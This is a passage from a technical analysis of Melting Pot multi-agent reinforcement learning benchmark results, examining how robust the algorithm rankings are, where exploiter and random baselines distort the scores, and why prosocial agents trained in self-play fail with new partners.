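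| Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Running with Scissors in the Matrix | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Chicken in the Matrix | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Stag Hunt in the Matrix | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| **All 21 games** | **0.46** | **0.47** | **0.51** |

The order matches the published one, but the margins are small. Without King of the Hill, one of the 21 games, V-MPO and OPRE tie at 0.49 and A3C follows at 0.47, so V-MPO's first place in 2021 depended on that game.

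OPRE's second place is even less secure. Without *Running with Scissors in the Matrix*, A3C moves ahead of it, 0.48 to 0.47. OPRE's designers built it for this two-player rock-paper-scissors game, so an advantage there is no surprise. But part of OPRE's 0.50 comes from how the scale works. In scenario 0 of that game, OPRE earned a return of 0.02, where 0 means breaking even. The exploiter, which should have set the top of the scale, earned 0.00, so OPRE's 0.02 counted as a perfect score of 1.

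If all 82 scenarios count equally, the averages spread further apart, to 0.53 for V-MPO, 0.45 for OPRE and 0.41 for A3C, partly because King of the Hill has six scenarios and some other games only two. OPRE then stays ahead of A3C whether or not Running with Scissors is included. If we instead count the scenarios in which each algorithm has the highest return of the three, V-MPO wins 30, A3C 23 and OPRE 22, with seven ties. Many of those wins are by a tenth of a point.

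Luck in training could also account for gaps this small. Suppose that retraining an algorithm typically moves its score on a game by 0.2 in either direction, independently for each game. The gap between two algorithms, averaged over 21 games with one run each, then has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of

$$0.2 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{21}} \approx 0.06$$

which is larger than V-MPO's lead of 0.04 over OPRE. The 0.2 is only an illustration, since nobody can measure the spread from a single run. But for the lead to be twice its standard error, the spread would have to be under 0.07, and a spread that small seems unlikely when several agents are learning at once.

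### Why the order changed in 2022

Agapiou and colleagues' main hypothesis is that PopArt explains both rankings. Only V-MPO had it in 2021, and ACB overtook V-MPO in 2022, when every algorithm had it. They remark that V-MPO now seems to perform worse than ACB, a much simpler algorithm.

The 2021 returns give this hypothesis mixed support. *King of the Hill* fits it well because an agent there can gain or lose a point on nearly every step, and without PopArt such large returns produce very large updates. *Territory: Rooms*, where players claim areas of the map for a steady reward, doesn't fit, since A3C scored 236.3 in self-play without PopArt while V-MPO scored 54.4 with it. OPRE also beat V-MPO in *Metabolic Cycles* without PopArt. PopArt may well have been decisive in some games, but it cannot explain all the differences between the algorithms' scores.

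OPRE is the harder case for the hypothesis. It received PopArt in 2022 as well, and it fell from second to last. Agapiou and colleagues suggest three possible reasons:

- PopArt may have helped ACB more than it helped OPRE.
- The scenarios added in 2022 may be harder for OPRE.
- The new hardware and training setup may have affected the two algorithms differently.

The averaging of co-players' views in OPRE's critic is a further suspect.

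These explanations, like the main hypothesis about ACB, are conjectures. Agapiou and colleagues did not report an experiment that changes one of these factors and holds the others fixed. Testing the PopArt explanations would require running each algorithm with and without PopArt. Testing the effect of averaging would require training OPRE with a different way of combining the co-players' views and comparing the two versions on games with many players.

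The suggestion about harder scenarios is easier to examine, because Agapiou and colleagues published learning curves for every scenario. One could rank the algorithms again on the games that appear in both releases, but this would give only a rough answer, since they changed the rules of several of those games.

A change to the scoring scale may also have hurt OPRE. In 2022 all three algorithms scored close to random on the Running with Scissors games, including the two-player ones. On the new repeated version, the ACB exploiter again did no better than random, so Agapiou and colleagues replaced it with an OPRE exploiter, which did very well. With a strong exploiter at the top of the scale, a return just above zero earns a score just above zero, whereas in 2021 it had earned OPRE a perfect score. It is unclear how much of OPRE's fall this explains, because the 2022 average covers many more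 games.

### How far to trust the rankings

Agapiou and colleagues wrote that their results "should not be interpreted as a definitive statement" on how any algorithm performs. They had not tuned each algorithm carefully or aimed for the best possible scores. They described the numbers as a reasonable rough estimate for off-the-shelf methods and encouraged other researchers to run their own baselines.

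That seems right, though the 2022 ranking is statistically more reliable than the 2021 one. With three runs per game and about 50 games, the standard error in the example above falls from 0.06 to about 0.02. But more runs cannot correct for uneven tuning. If V-MPO's settings happened to be further from ideal than ACB's, V-MPO would be at the same disadvantage in every run. Its learning rate was eight times higher in 2022 than in 2021, which suggests that the right value was still uncertain.

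The scale also gives some games more influence over the ranking than others. In *Coins*, a two-player game, the random agent does so badly that every trained agent scores well by comparison, and the differences between algorithms almost vanish. Where the exploiter fails, small differences between algorithms can decide which one gets a 1. Agapiou and colleagues list 11 scenarios in which the exploiter did no better than random and they did not replace it.

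An average score also combines largely unrelated abilities. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Beyond the high score*, using entries to the 2023 contest. The organizers had labelled each of the 51 test scenarios with the kinds of cooperation it demands, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues used these labels to estimate how likely each entry was to do well with and without a given demand.

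The higher-scoring entries stood out mainly in scenarios without such demands. Some lower-scoring entries had better estimated abilities in reciprocity and convention following than some higher-scoring ones. The estimates are uncertain because a few demands appear in only a handful of scenarios, and the labels predicted the scores poorly for several entries. The estimates are also for contest entries, not the baseline algorithms, and contest entries could include hand-written policies.

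V-MPO's 2021 lead is somewhat similar, though. King of the Hill rewards teamwork only as a way to beat another team. A researcher choosing an algorithm for a social dilemma would learn more from the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt rows of the table above, where V-MPO came last.

### Independent runs

The closest thing to an outside check comes from Mehta, Mahajan and Kumar (2023), who released *marl-jax*, a software package for training groups of agents and testing them with unfamiliar co-players. It includes what they describe as the first open-source implementation of OPRE, which they compared with an agent they label IMPALA. That agent is a standard actor-critic that learns with V-trace, so it is very similar to ACB, though it may lack ACB's contrastive loss and PopArt.

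They trained on four games. *Daycare* and *Externality Mushrooms: Dense* were added to the suite in 2022, and they report only IMPALA's results for the mushroom game. The table gives their raw returns in self-play and in each numbered scenario.

| Game and algorithm | Self-play | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running with Scissors, IMPALA | 0.00 | −7.10 | −2.65 | 5.97 | 11.52 | 0.66 | | | | | |
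| Running with Scissors, OPRE | 0.00 | 4.91 | 3.79 | 10.52 | 13.52 | 6.60 | | | | | |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, IMPALA | 106.85 | 131.00 | 176.54 | 79.58 | 62.80 | 48.63 | 65.82 | 101.83 | 83.33 | 77.75 | 78.41 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, OPRE | 38.18 | 59.71 | 114.69 | 27.97 | 41.76 | 38.75 | 47.66 | 40.34 | 49.82 | 32.59 | 74.62 |
| Daycare, IMPALA | 65.94 | 0.89 | 109.11 | 0.22 | 154.56 | | | | | | |
| Daycare, OPRE | 67.83 | 0.33 | 126.00 | 0.00 | 171.33 | | | | | | |
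| Mushrooms, IMPALA | 91.56 | 547.70 | 13.21 | 293.02 | 38.04 | | | | | | |

OPRE won all five Running with Scissors scenarios, and IMPALA won all ten Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios. In 2021, OPRE was also ahead of A3C in Running with Scissors and slightly behind it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Running with Scissors was OPRE's strongest game in two separate implementations, which is better evidence than either report's overall average. But IMPALA's lead over OPRE in the Prisoner's Dilemma is much wider than A3C's was in 2021, when OPRE and A3C both scored 7.1 in self-play.

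Mehta and colleagues most likely used the repeated versions of the two matrix games from 2022, in which two players meet many times per episode. They describe the games as coming from the 2021 release, but the 2021 Prisoner's Dilemma has six scenarios, not ten. Their Running with Scissors returns also reach 13.52, while no agent in the 2021 report earned more than 0.39 in the two-player game.

In Daycare, the choice of algorithm mattered much less than the choice of partner. OPRE scored 3% higher than IMPALA in self-play and 15% higher in scenario 1. But both algorithms earned over 100 points in scenario 1 and less than 1 point in scenario 0, where they had a different partner. IMPALA's return also varied widely in the mushroom game, from 13.21 to 547.70.

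Mehta and colleagues' tables can show which of the two algorithms did better on a scenario, but not whether either did well, because they include no random agent or exploiter for comparison. Without those baselines, readers can't convert the returns into performance scores or average them across games. The tables also give no measure of spread between runs.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of A3C, V-MPO and OPRE on the whole suite since then. Newer papers that use Melting Pot's games often compare against PPO (proximal policy optimization), an actor-critic method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The 2024 paper *CoDreamer* reports that agents that learn a model of their world clearly outperformed independent PPO learners on its four games, in self-play and with all rewards added into one shared total.

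In *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning*, Zhang, Imani and colleagues (2026) ran five standard algorithms on three Melting Pot games, with five runs each. One was an independent actor-critic learner related to A3C, and three were variants of PPO. The best algorithm again varied by game. Their claims are about the returns agents reach in training, so the results don't update the 2022 ranking, which was based on play with unfamiliar co-players.

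## How far do the algorithms fall short of agents trained on the test itself?

The gap varies widely between scenarios. In the 2021 results, the standard algorithms nearly matched the exploiter (the agent that trains directly on the test scenario) in some games, earned almost nothing by comparison in others, and beat it in about 30% of scenarios.

The table below sorts the 82 scenarios with bots by how well the best selfish agent (A3C, OPRE or V-MPO) did in each. The score is the fraction of the gap between the random agent's return and the exploiter's that this agent closed, calculated from the returns that Leibo and colleagues reported.

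| Best of the three algorithms | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Earned more than the exploiter | 25 |
| Covered at least three quarters of the distance | 20 |
| Covered between one quarter and three quarters | 18 |
| Covered less than one quarter | 18 |
| Earned 0, as did the exploiter | 1 |

This count makes the algorithms look better than any one of them was across all the scenarios, because it uses the best of the three results in each scenario. Even so, in 18 scenarios all three failed almost completely at something that an agent of the same kind could learn.

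### The widest gaps

The next table gives some of the widest gaps, with one narrow gap at the bottom for comparison. The last column is the best baseline's performance score.

| Scenario | Random | Best baseline | Exploiter | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory: Rooms, 1 | 1.8 | 27.3 (A3C) | 273.4 | 0.09 |
| Capture the Flag, 0 | −12.9 | −12.3 (V-MPO) | −1.8 | 0.05 |
| Capture the Flag, 2 | −3.8 | −3.7 (OPRE) | 5.7 | 0.04 |
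| Arena Running with Scissors, 2 | 0.00 | 0.06 (V-MPO) | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Running with Scissors, 2 | −0.01 | 0.07 (OPRE) | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 4 | 5.0 | 52.3 (A3C) | 60.8 | 0.85 |

On Territory: Rooms, the random agent was the worst agent tested and the exploiter was the best, so A3C's score is

$$\frac{27.3 - 1.8}{273.4 - 1.8} = \frac{25.5}{271.6} \approx 0.09$$

In this game nine players start in separate rooms and claim resources by touching them or firing a beam at them. A claimed resource starts earning points for its owner after 100 steps, at an average of 0.01 per step, so holding one for the whole 1,000-step episode earns about 9 points. Players can fire a second beam that destroys resources and removes other players for the rest of the episode. A removed player loses everything it has claimed.

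In self-play, A3C agents earned 236.3 each, about what a player would earn by holding 26 resources from start to finish. In scenario 1, a single A3C agent joined eight bots that had become fairly aggressive after training alongside extremely aggressive players. It earned 27.3, equivalent to holding about three resources. The exploiter earned 273.4, equivalent to about 30 resources and more than A3C agents earned in peaceful self-play. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the best plan for a lone visitor is often to wait until its neighbours have fought, then take over the territory of those who have been eliminated.

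The exploiter was also an A3C agent with the same training budget, so apart from chance variation in a single run, the tenfold difference comes from the partners each agent trained with. A3C could learn to do well among these bots, but self-play did not reward the behavior this required.

In *Capture the Flag*, two teams of four paint the floor and try to carry the other team's flag back to their own base. The bots had learned from a detailed reward: 1 point for knocking out an opponent, 2 for knocking out a flag carrier, 3 for returning a dropped flag, 5 for picking up the enemy flag and 25 for capturing it. The focal agents had only the game's own reward, which is much harder to learn from when a team has never captured a flag.

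The algorithms seem to have learned almost nothing useful in Capture the Flag. In scenario 1, the random agent lost by less (−14.2) than A3C (−14.4), OPRE (−14.3) and V-MPO (−14.6). The exploiters also lost, narrowly, in the two scenarios where a whole focal team faced a team of bots. In the two where one focal agent joined three bots against four others, the exploiters earned 5.7 and 5.5, while every algorithm had a negative return. In 2022, Agapiou and colleagues again found scores very close to random in Capture the Flag, and also in the cooking games.

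*Arena Running with Scissors* is the eight-player version of the rock-paper-scissors game. Every player starts with one rock, one paper and one scissors, and encounters work as in the other "in the Matrix" games. Suppose an opponent has picked up *m* extra rocks and the focal player has picked up *k* extra papers. The payoff rule then reduces to

$$r = \frac{k}{k+3} \times \frac{m}{m+3}$$

With three extra of each, the focal player earns 0.25. A player who has collected nothing, or equal amounts of everything, earns 0 whatever the opponent holds. In scenario 2, where the four bots always collect rock, A3C earned 0.00 and OPRE earned 0.01, as one would expect from agents whose choice of resource was unrelated to their opponents. The exploiter's 0.60 could come from two or three encounters that each earn about 0.25. V-MPO earned 0.06, a tenth of the exploiter's return.

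### Some of the gap is unavoidable

An exploiter always faces the same kind of opponent, an advantage that no agent under test can have. Against the rock bots, it can head for the paper from the first step. An agent under test has to find out what its opponents are collecting, and in the two-player game it sees only a 5-by-5 window of the map.

Agapiou and colleagues make a similar point about the Prisoner's Dilemma scenario where one focal player visits seven cooperators. Always defecting earns the most there, but only a player who already knows that the others will never retaliate can safely do it, because the same policy would do badly in the scenarios with grim reciprocators. In 2021 the exploiter earned 55.7 among the cooperators and A3C earned 30.9, partly because A3C lacked that knowledge.

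This can be written as an inequality. If a game has *K* scenarios and *R*ₖ(π) is the return of policy π in scenario *k*, then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_{\pi} R_k(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k(\pi)$$

The left side is what perfect exploiters would average, each in its own scenario. The right side is the highest average one policy could reach across all the scenarios. The two are equal only if a single policy is the best possible in every scenario.

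The gap can be large in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that always collects paper beats the rock bots, ties with the paper bots and loses to the scissors bots, so it averages 0, while three exploiters, each specialized against one type of bot, all win. An agent that scouts its opponent first can score anywhere in between. In the 2021 two-player game, the exploiters earned 0.39, 0.38 and 0.37 against pure rock, paper and scissors bots. OPRE, an algorithm designed to infer what an opponent is doing, earned 0.07, 0.03 and 0.05, averaging about 13% of the exploiters' score.

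These numbers don't show how much of the remaining 87% an agent that had to scout could have gained. One way to find out would be to train a single exploiter on a random mix of all of a game's scenarios, so that it had to work out which one it was in.

### When the exploiter is no upper bound

An exploiter can also do worse than agents that never saw the test. The clearest example is *Commons Harvest: Closed*, where sixteen players eat apples that can grow back. On each step, an eaten apple returns with probability 0.025 if at least three apples remain nearby, 0.005 if two remain, 0.001 if one remains, and 0 if none do, so a patch never recovers once players strip it completely. The average wait is 40 steps with three neighbours and 1,000 steps, a whole episode, with one.

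The apples grow in rooms with a single entrance, which one player can defend by knocking out anyone who comes down the corridor. With no competitors inside the room, that player has good reason to leave enough apples to regrow.

| Scenario | Focal players | Bots | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 2 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 96.8 | 36.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 42.5 | 37.0 | 91.4 | 29.3 |
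| 2 | 4 | 12 | 44.0 | 34.4 | 81.2 | 0.0 |

All three algorithms beat the exploiter in every scenario. In scenario 2, the exploiter earned 0.0, the same as the random agent, even though it had trained with the same bots it played against.

Leibo and colleagues give two reasons why exploiters sometimes fail. One is that an exploiter learns poorly against strong bots. It starts untrained and faces competent opponents from its first episode, so it loses whatever it does. In A3C, the critic soon learns to predict this heavy loss, so the advantage of every action is close to zero and the agent can't learn which actions were less bad. In self-play, the opponents also start untrained and improve at about the same pace. Leibo and colleagues cite the exploiter's failures in Running with Scissors and King of the Hill, where it mostly lost as badly as the random agent.

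The two-player Running with Scissors results fit this explanation well. The exploiter learned to beat bots that always play the same thing, but it earned 0.00 against a "gullible" bot, which collects the counter to whatever its opponent seems to be collecting. To beat that bot, an agent has to feint, for example by starting on rock, waiting for the bot to go for paper, and then collecting scissors. An untrained agent is unlikely to find this sequence by chance. The exploiter also earned 0.00 when the bot's fixed choice varied between episodes and it had to scout to find out which one it faced.

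The other reason is that each exploiter learns selfishly, from its own reward, and in some games selfish learners do badly as a group. In *Commons Harvest: Open*, where nobody can defend an apple patch, 14 focal players met two aggressive bots in scenario 0. The exploiter, A3C and OPRE each earned 16.1, and V-MPO earned 16.2. Training on the test made no difference, because the 14 exploiters destroyed the patches just as ordinary selfish agents do. In self-play, agents choosing actions at random earned 30.0 in this game, nearly double what the selfish algorithms earned, presumably because they eat too slowly to destroy the patches.

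The failure in scenario 2 of Commons Harvest: Closed looks more like the strong-bots problem, although Leibo and colleagues do not discuss that case. The twelve bots there are quick to fire and can guard the rooms. An exploiter that never gets past the door eats no apples, so it receives no reward to learn from. V-MPO's agents had already learned to take and hold rooms in self-play, where at first no agent could defend a room well.

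To address the selfishness problem, Leibo and colleagues propose exploiters that share reward within the focal group. This suits the benchmark, which scores the mean return of the focal players, whereas a selfish exploiter in a group of 14 learns to maximize only its own return. Agents trained on shared reward earned more than the selfish exploiter in four of the seven Clean Up scenarios. In a Prisoner's Dilemma scenario with six focal players and two cooperative bots, prosocial V-MPO earned 13.8 and the exploiter earned 11.5.

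Sharing reward would not help against strong bots, though. The two-player Running with Scissors game has one focal player, who has nobody to share with, and in King of the Hill the whole team already receives the same reward. It would be better to train the exploiter in self-play first, where its early opponents are easier, and then continue training it on the test scenario against the actual bots. Neither report describes an exploiter trained this way.

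### The failures in 2022

Agapiou and colleagues published a list of scenarios in which the exploiter did no better than the random agent.

| Game | Scenarios | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 1 | Four focal players and three free riders |
| Collaborative Cooking: Asymmetric, Circuit and Cramped | 2 | A partner that never moves |
| Collaborative Cooking: Figure Eight | 2 | Five focal players and one bot that never moves |
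| Commons Harvest: Closed | 3 | Five focal players and two bots that fire at others |
| King of the Hill | 0, 1, 3 | Two teams fight over the centre of the map |
| Predator Prey: Random Forest | 3 | Some players hunt the others |
| Running with Scissors: Repeated | 0 to 4 | Two players meet many times |
| Territory: Inside Out | 1 | Players claim resources |

That makes 16 scenarios out of more than 250, or about 6%. By the same standard, about eight of the 82 exploiters failed in 2021, mostly in King of the Hill. But this standard is lenient, because an exploiter can score well above random and still score lower than agents that have never met the bots, as in scenarios 0 and 1 of Commons Harvest: Closed in 2021. So the list probably misses some scenarios where the exploiter is a poor ceiling.

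The four cooking failures suggest a cause that Leibo and colleagues did not list. The exploiter has to discover a whole recipe without help, and it gets no reward until a finished dish is delivered, which random actions almost never achieve. A bot that stands still is not a strong opponent, and selfishness is not the problem either.

Agapiou and colleagues replaced the exploiter in only one game on the list, Running with Scissors: Repeated. The first exploiter, trained with ACB, failed there, but one trained with OPRE succeeded, so the failure came from a limit of ACB. Exploiters are meant to show what a scenario allows, but an exploiter's return is only a lower bound on what is possible.

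The replacement also gives a cleaner comparison than most in either report. OPRE agents trained in self-play scored close to random on this game, while OPRE agents trained with the bots did very well. The algorithm could therefore represent and learn a good policy, but self-play did not produce one.

Agapiou and colleagues point out that a failed exploiter inflates the other algorithms' scores. In scenario 2 of Commons Harvest: Closed in 2021, V-MPO had the best return, 81.2, so it scored 1, and A3C's 44.0 scored 0.54. If a competent exploiter had earned 160, V-MPO would have scored 0.51 and A3C 0.28, with no change in how either played.

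### Coins: a bad floor

The random agent can also distort scores. Agapiou and colleagues added *Coins*, a two-player game, to the suite in 2022. Each player has a colour, and coins of both colours appear around a room. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2.

Suppose 100 coins appear, 50 of each colour. If both players take only their own colour, each earns 50. If both take every coin they can reach, each collects about 50, of which 25 are the other player's colour, and each earns 50 − 2 × 25 = 0. Two defectors therefore earn zero on average, no matter how many coins they collect.

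A random agent does much worse when its partner grabs everything. If it picks up 5 coins while the partner takes the other 95, about half of which are the random agent's colour, it earns roughly 5 − 95 = −90. Now suppose the partner is a reciprocator, which cooperates until the focal player takes its coins and then grabs everything for a while. A cooperative exploiter would earn 50, a steady defector would earn about 0, and the random agent would soon provoke the partner and end up near −90. The defector's performance score would be

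$$\frac{0 - (-90)}{50 - (-90)} \approx 0.64$$

The numbers are invented, but Agapiou and colleagues describe the same distortion. They watched the trained agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate.

Some of those high scores could be genuine, however. In four of the seven Coins scenarios the partner reciprocates, so the best response is to cooperate. In the other three the partner always cooperates, always defects, or may be either type, and the best response is to take every coin, which is what a population of pure defectors does. An average over all seven therefore mixes real success with an artefact of the scale, and it obscures the results on the four scenarios that test whether an agent can cooperate.

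Agapiou and colleagues report the distortion for all seven scenarios. This is a little puzzling for the scenario where the partner always cooperates, since a partner that takes only its own colour cannot lower the random agent's score. The partner may not have cooperated consistently.

### Collaborative Cooking: paid for someone else's work

In the *Collaborative Cooking* games, players carry ingredients to a pot and deliver finished dishes. The 2021 release had two versions for four players. In *Impassable*, a counter divides the kitchen, so nobody can complete a dish alone. In *Passable*, one player can do every step, though less efficiently than a coordinated group.

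None of the algorithms learned to cook. Every one of them, selfish or prosocial, had a self-play score of 0.0 in both versions. Their returns in the test scenarios were nevertheless often high:

| Scenario | Random | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impassable, 0 (1 focal, 3 bots) | 198.6 | 211.7 | 193.0 | 125.0 | 268.9 |
| Impassable, 1 (3 focal, 1 bot) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 34.0 |
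| Passable, 0 (1 focal, 3 bots) | 247.8 | 252.2 | 230.6 | 161.5 | 268.0 |
| Passable, 1 (3 focal, 1 bot) | 108.8 | 108.9 | 107.5 | 67.3 | 118.3 |

The focal players receive reward for dishes that the bots deliver. In Passable, a random agent among three competent bots earned 247.8. Even a single bot that did everything itself earned 108.8 for each of three random agents. Scenario 1 of Impassable was the only one where the focal players received nothing without contributing, because one bot cannot finish a dish alone from its side of the counter.

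V-MPO did much worse than a random agent in three of the four scenarios. A random agent's moves tend to cancel out, so it stays near where it started, while an agent that has learned to move with purpose but not to cook gets in the way.

This can give a random agent a high performance score. In scenario 0 of Passable, V-MPO's return of 161.5 was the lowest and scored 0, and the exploiter's 268.0 scored 1. The random agent's return of 247.8 therefore scored (247.8 − 161.5)/(268.0 − 161.5) = 0.81, close to A3C's 0.85. Someone who saw only A3C's score would think it cooked very well. In scenario 0 of Impassable, the random agent scored 0.51 and A3C scored 0.60.

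In 2022 the random agent outscored every other agent on scenario 0, where the bots are skilled, so it got the top min-max score of 1 even though it ignores everything it sees. Agapiou and colleagues explain that it stayed out of the bots' way, while the trained agents interfered with them.

Researchers usually give agents in similar cooking games an extra training reward for useful intermediate steps. Melting Pot supports this reward, but Agapiou and colleagues left it off to treat all the games alike. They say this explains the zeros in self-play, since several players rarely stumble on a complete recipe together. The baselines therefore show that these algorithms can't learn to cook from the final reward alone in a billion steps, but they don't show how well the algorithms would do with the intermediate reward.

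### Reading a score near 0 or 1

To interpret a performance score near 0 or 1, a reader has to check which agents set the two ends of the scale.

A score near 0 is most informative when the random agent scores lowest and the exploiter scores far higher. This is the case in Territory: Rooms, so A3C's 0.09 there is a real failure, though part of the gap may come from things an agent could not have known about the bots in advance. In the 2021 cooking games, a score of 0 meant doing worse than the random agent, and V-MPO would have done better by doing nothing.

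A score near 1 is most informative when the exploiter trained successfully. *Chicken in the Matrix* is like the Prisoner's Dilemma, except that mutual defection gives both players the worst outcome. Against bots in this game that try to take advantage of cooperative players, A3C earned a return of 14.1, compared with 14.3 for the exploiter and 0.7 for the random agent. A3C's score of 0.99 means that it did about as well as an A3C agent trained on those bots. It is still unknown whether a better algorithm could earn a higher return, such as 20.

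Scores could instead be set so that the random agent gets 0 and the exploiter gets 1, with other agents allowed to fall outside that range. V-MPO would then score about −4.3 on scenario 0 of Passable, which would at least make the problem visible. This formula fails where the exploiter learned nothing. In scenario 2 of Commons Harvest: Closed, both reference agents earned 0.0, so it would divide by zero.

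The 2022 baselines set the scale for the 2023 contest, and Tešić and colleagues explain that entries can also score above or below its range. However, a score of 1 can be a very low bar. Under the same rule, A3C's return of 27.3 would set the top of the scale for the 2021 results on Territory: Rooms, and the exploiter would score more than 10.

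## Why does cooperation learned in self-play fail with new partners?

In the 2021 experiments, groups trained on a shared reward often learned to cooperate well with one another but earned very little with new partners. Leibo and colleagues describe this as overfitting, which means that a model fits its training data closely but does badly on new data. In a multi-agent game, the training data include the other agents in the group.

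Three "in the Matrix" games, *Prisoner's Dilemma*, *Stag Hunt*, and *Bach or Stravinsky*, show the problem most clearly. In *Stag Hunt*, eight players collect resources that stand for stag or hare. Two players who both hold stag earn 4 each. A player holding hare earns 2 whatever its partner holds, and a player holding stag earns nothing if its partner holds hare. In *Bach or Stravinsky*, two players earn something only if their choices match. Half of the players earn 3 for matching on Bach and 2 for matching on Stravinsky, and the other half earn the reverse.

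The table compares selfish and prosocial OPRE agents in these games, first in self-play and then with bots.

| Game and partners | Selfish OPRE | Prosocial OPRE | Exploiter | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, self-play | 29.5 | 41.6 | | 1.2 |
| Stag Hunt, one visitor among seven hare players | 26.4 | 2.4 | 54.4 | 1.3 |
| Bach or Stravinsky, self-play | 10.4 | 10.6 | | 0.4 |
| Bach or Stravinsky, a visitor among Bach players | 8.9 | 1.6 | 14.9 | 0.1 |
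| Prisoner's Dilemma, self-play | 7.1 | 22.8 | | 0.9 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, six focal players and two defectors | 7.3 | 6.6 | 7.8 | 0.5 |

In Stag Hunt, the prosocial group earned 41% more than the selfish group in self-play, but a prosocial visitor among hare players earned barely more than a random agent. In Bach or Stravinsky, the two groups earned the same in self-play, but the selfish visitor earned over five times as much as the prosocial one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prosocial group earned three times as much as the selfish group in self-play, but slightly less once two of the eight players were defectors.

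Each of these numbers comes from a single training run. But the prosocial variants of A3C and V-MPO also earned less than their selfish counterparts in all three test scenarios, so the prosocial variant did worse in all nine comparisons. The gaps in the Prisoner's Dilemma scenario are only about 1 point and could be due to chance. The drops from the self-play scores, from 20.0 to 6.3 for prosocial A3C and from 18.6 to 6.2 for prosocial V-MPO, are far too large to be explained that way.

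All of this applies to the 2021 agents and rules. In 2022, after the encounter rules changed, prosocial agents did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt. The next section covers this result.

### Cooperators who only ever met cooperators

Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that prosocial agents learned nothing but cooperative strategies in self-play, which left them "exploitable by defectors" in the test. The Stag Hunt payoffs show how this could happen:

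$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

The rows are a player's own choice, with stag on top, and the columns are its partner's choice in the same order.

Suppose that a share *p* of the other players hold stag. A selfish player earns 4*p* on average by holding stag and 2 by holding hare, so stag is better when *p* is above 1/2. A prosocial player also counts what its partner earns. Holding stag earns the pair 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*) on average, and holding hare earns them 2*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so stag is better when *p* is above 1/4. A prosocial group can therefore reach the all-stag outcome when fewer players hold stag at the start. Prosocial OPRE seems to have done so, although prosocial A3C and V-MPO earned slightly less in self-play than the selfish versions.

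Once the whole group plays stag, *p* stays near 1 for the rest of training. To do well among hare players, an agent has to notice that they are collecting hare and switch to hare itself. Its LSTM has the memory for this, but no training episode rewards the switch, so the update rule never strengthens it. The agent may also lose a response it had early on, when its partners still behaved erratically, because training keeps adjusting the weights to suit its current partners. Leibo and colleagues raise the same worry about *Territory: Rooms*, where a group that has divided the map peacefully may have forgotten how to defend itself.

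A visitor that holds only stag earns 0 from every encounter with a hare player. Prosocial OPRE's 2.4 is close to that.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the shared reward itself teaches agents to tolerate defectors. Two cooperators earn 6 between them, a cooperator and a defector earn 4, and two defectors earn 2, so a player adds 2 to the pair's total by cooperating, whatever its partner does. A prosocial agent that met defectors throughout training would still have good reason to cooperate with them, because the defector's 4 points count as much toward its reward as its own points do. In the test, though, only the focal players' rewards count. Lack of practice can explain the failure among hare players, but more practice with the same reward might not have helped much in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

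The loss in the Prisoner's Dilemma is larger than random encounters would explain. Two defecting bots among eight players cut prosocial OPRE's return by 71%. If players met at random, two of a cooperator's seven possible partners would defect, and its return would fall by only about 29%, from 22.8 to 16.3.

Part of the difference probably comes from the 2021 rule that removed the lower-earning player for 200 steps. A defector that meets a cooperator earns 4, removes the cooperator from the round and can go straight to the next one. When all six focal players cooperate, each encounter between two of them earns 6 points in total, which adds 1 to the focal per-capita return. A return of 6.6 therefore means roughly 6.6 such encounters per episode. If the focal players had always met one another before they met the bots, they could have had about 20 (five in each of four rounds).

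### Prosocial agents also failed with friendly partners

If defectors were the whole problem, prosocial agents would do well among cooperative strangers. Leibo and colleagues included several scenarios of that kind.

| Game and partners | Selfish OPRE | Prosocial OPRE | Exploiter | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, one visitor among seven stag players | 34.1 | 16.4 | 65.9 | 2.7 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, one visitor among seven cooperators | 28.2 | 5.5 | 55.7 | 1.9 |
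| Prisoner's Dilemma, six focal players and two cooperators | 10.8 | 11.9 | 11.5 | 1.8 |
| Bach or Stravinsky, a visitor among Stravinsky players | 1.3 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 0.4 |

A prosocial agent that joins a group of stag players only has to do what it did in self-play, but it earned 16.4 with them, compared with 41.6 in self-play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, prosocial OPRE earned 5.5 when it joined seven unconditional cooperators, less than it earned when the group included two defectors. Selfish OPRE earned 28.2 with the same seven cooperators.

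The scenario with six focal players and two cooperators is the most useful one, because it differs from the scenario with two defectors mainly in how the strangers behave. Prosocial OPRE's return fell from 22.8 in self-play to 11.9 with two cooperators and 6.6 with two defectors, so about two thirds of the loss seen with defectors occurred even without them. With the same two cooperators, prosocial A3C fell from 20.0 to 13.7 and prosocial V-MPO from 18.6 to 13.8.

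Fixed roles within the group can't explain that fall, because a group made up entirely of copies of one prosocial OPRE policy still earned 21.9 (a later section covers this test).

Bach or Stravinsky fits the explanation even less well, though Leibo and colleagues offer it as an example. The game has no option to defect, and two players who fail to match both earn 0, so neither gains at the other's expense. The prosocial group also doesn't seem to have settled on Stravinsky and kept playing it among Bach players, because it should then have done well among Stravinsky players, where it earned only 1.0.

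### Too few encounters

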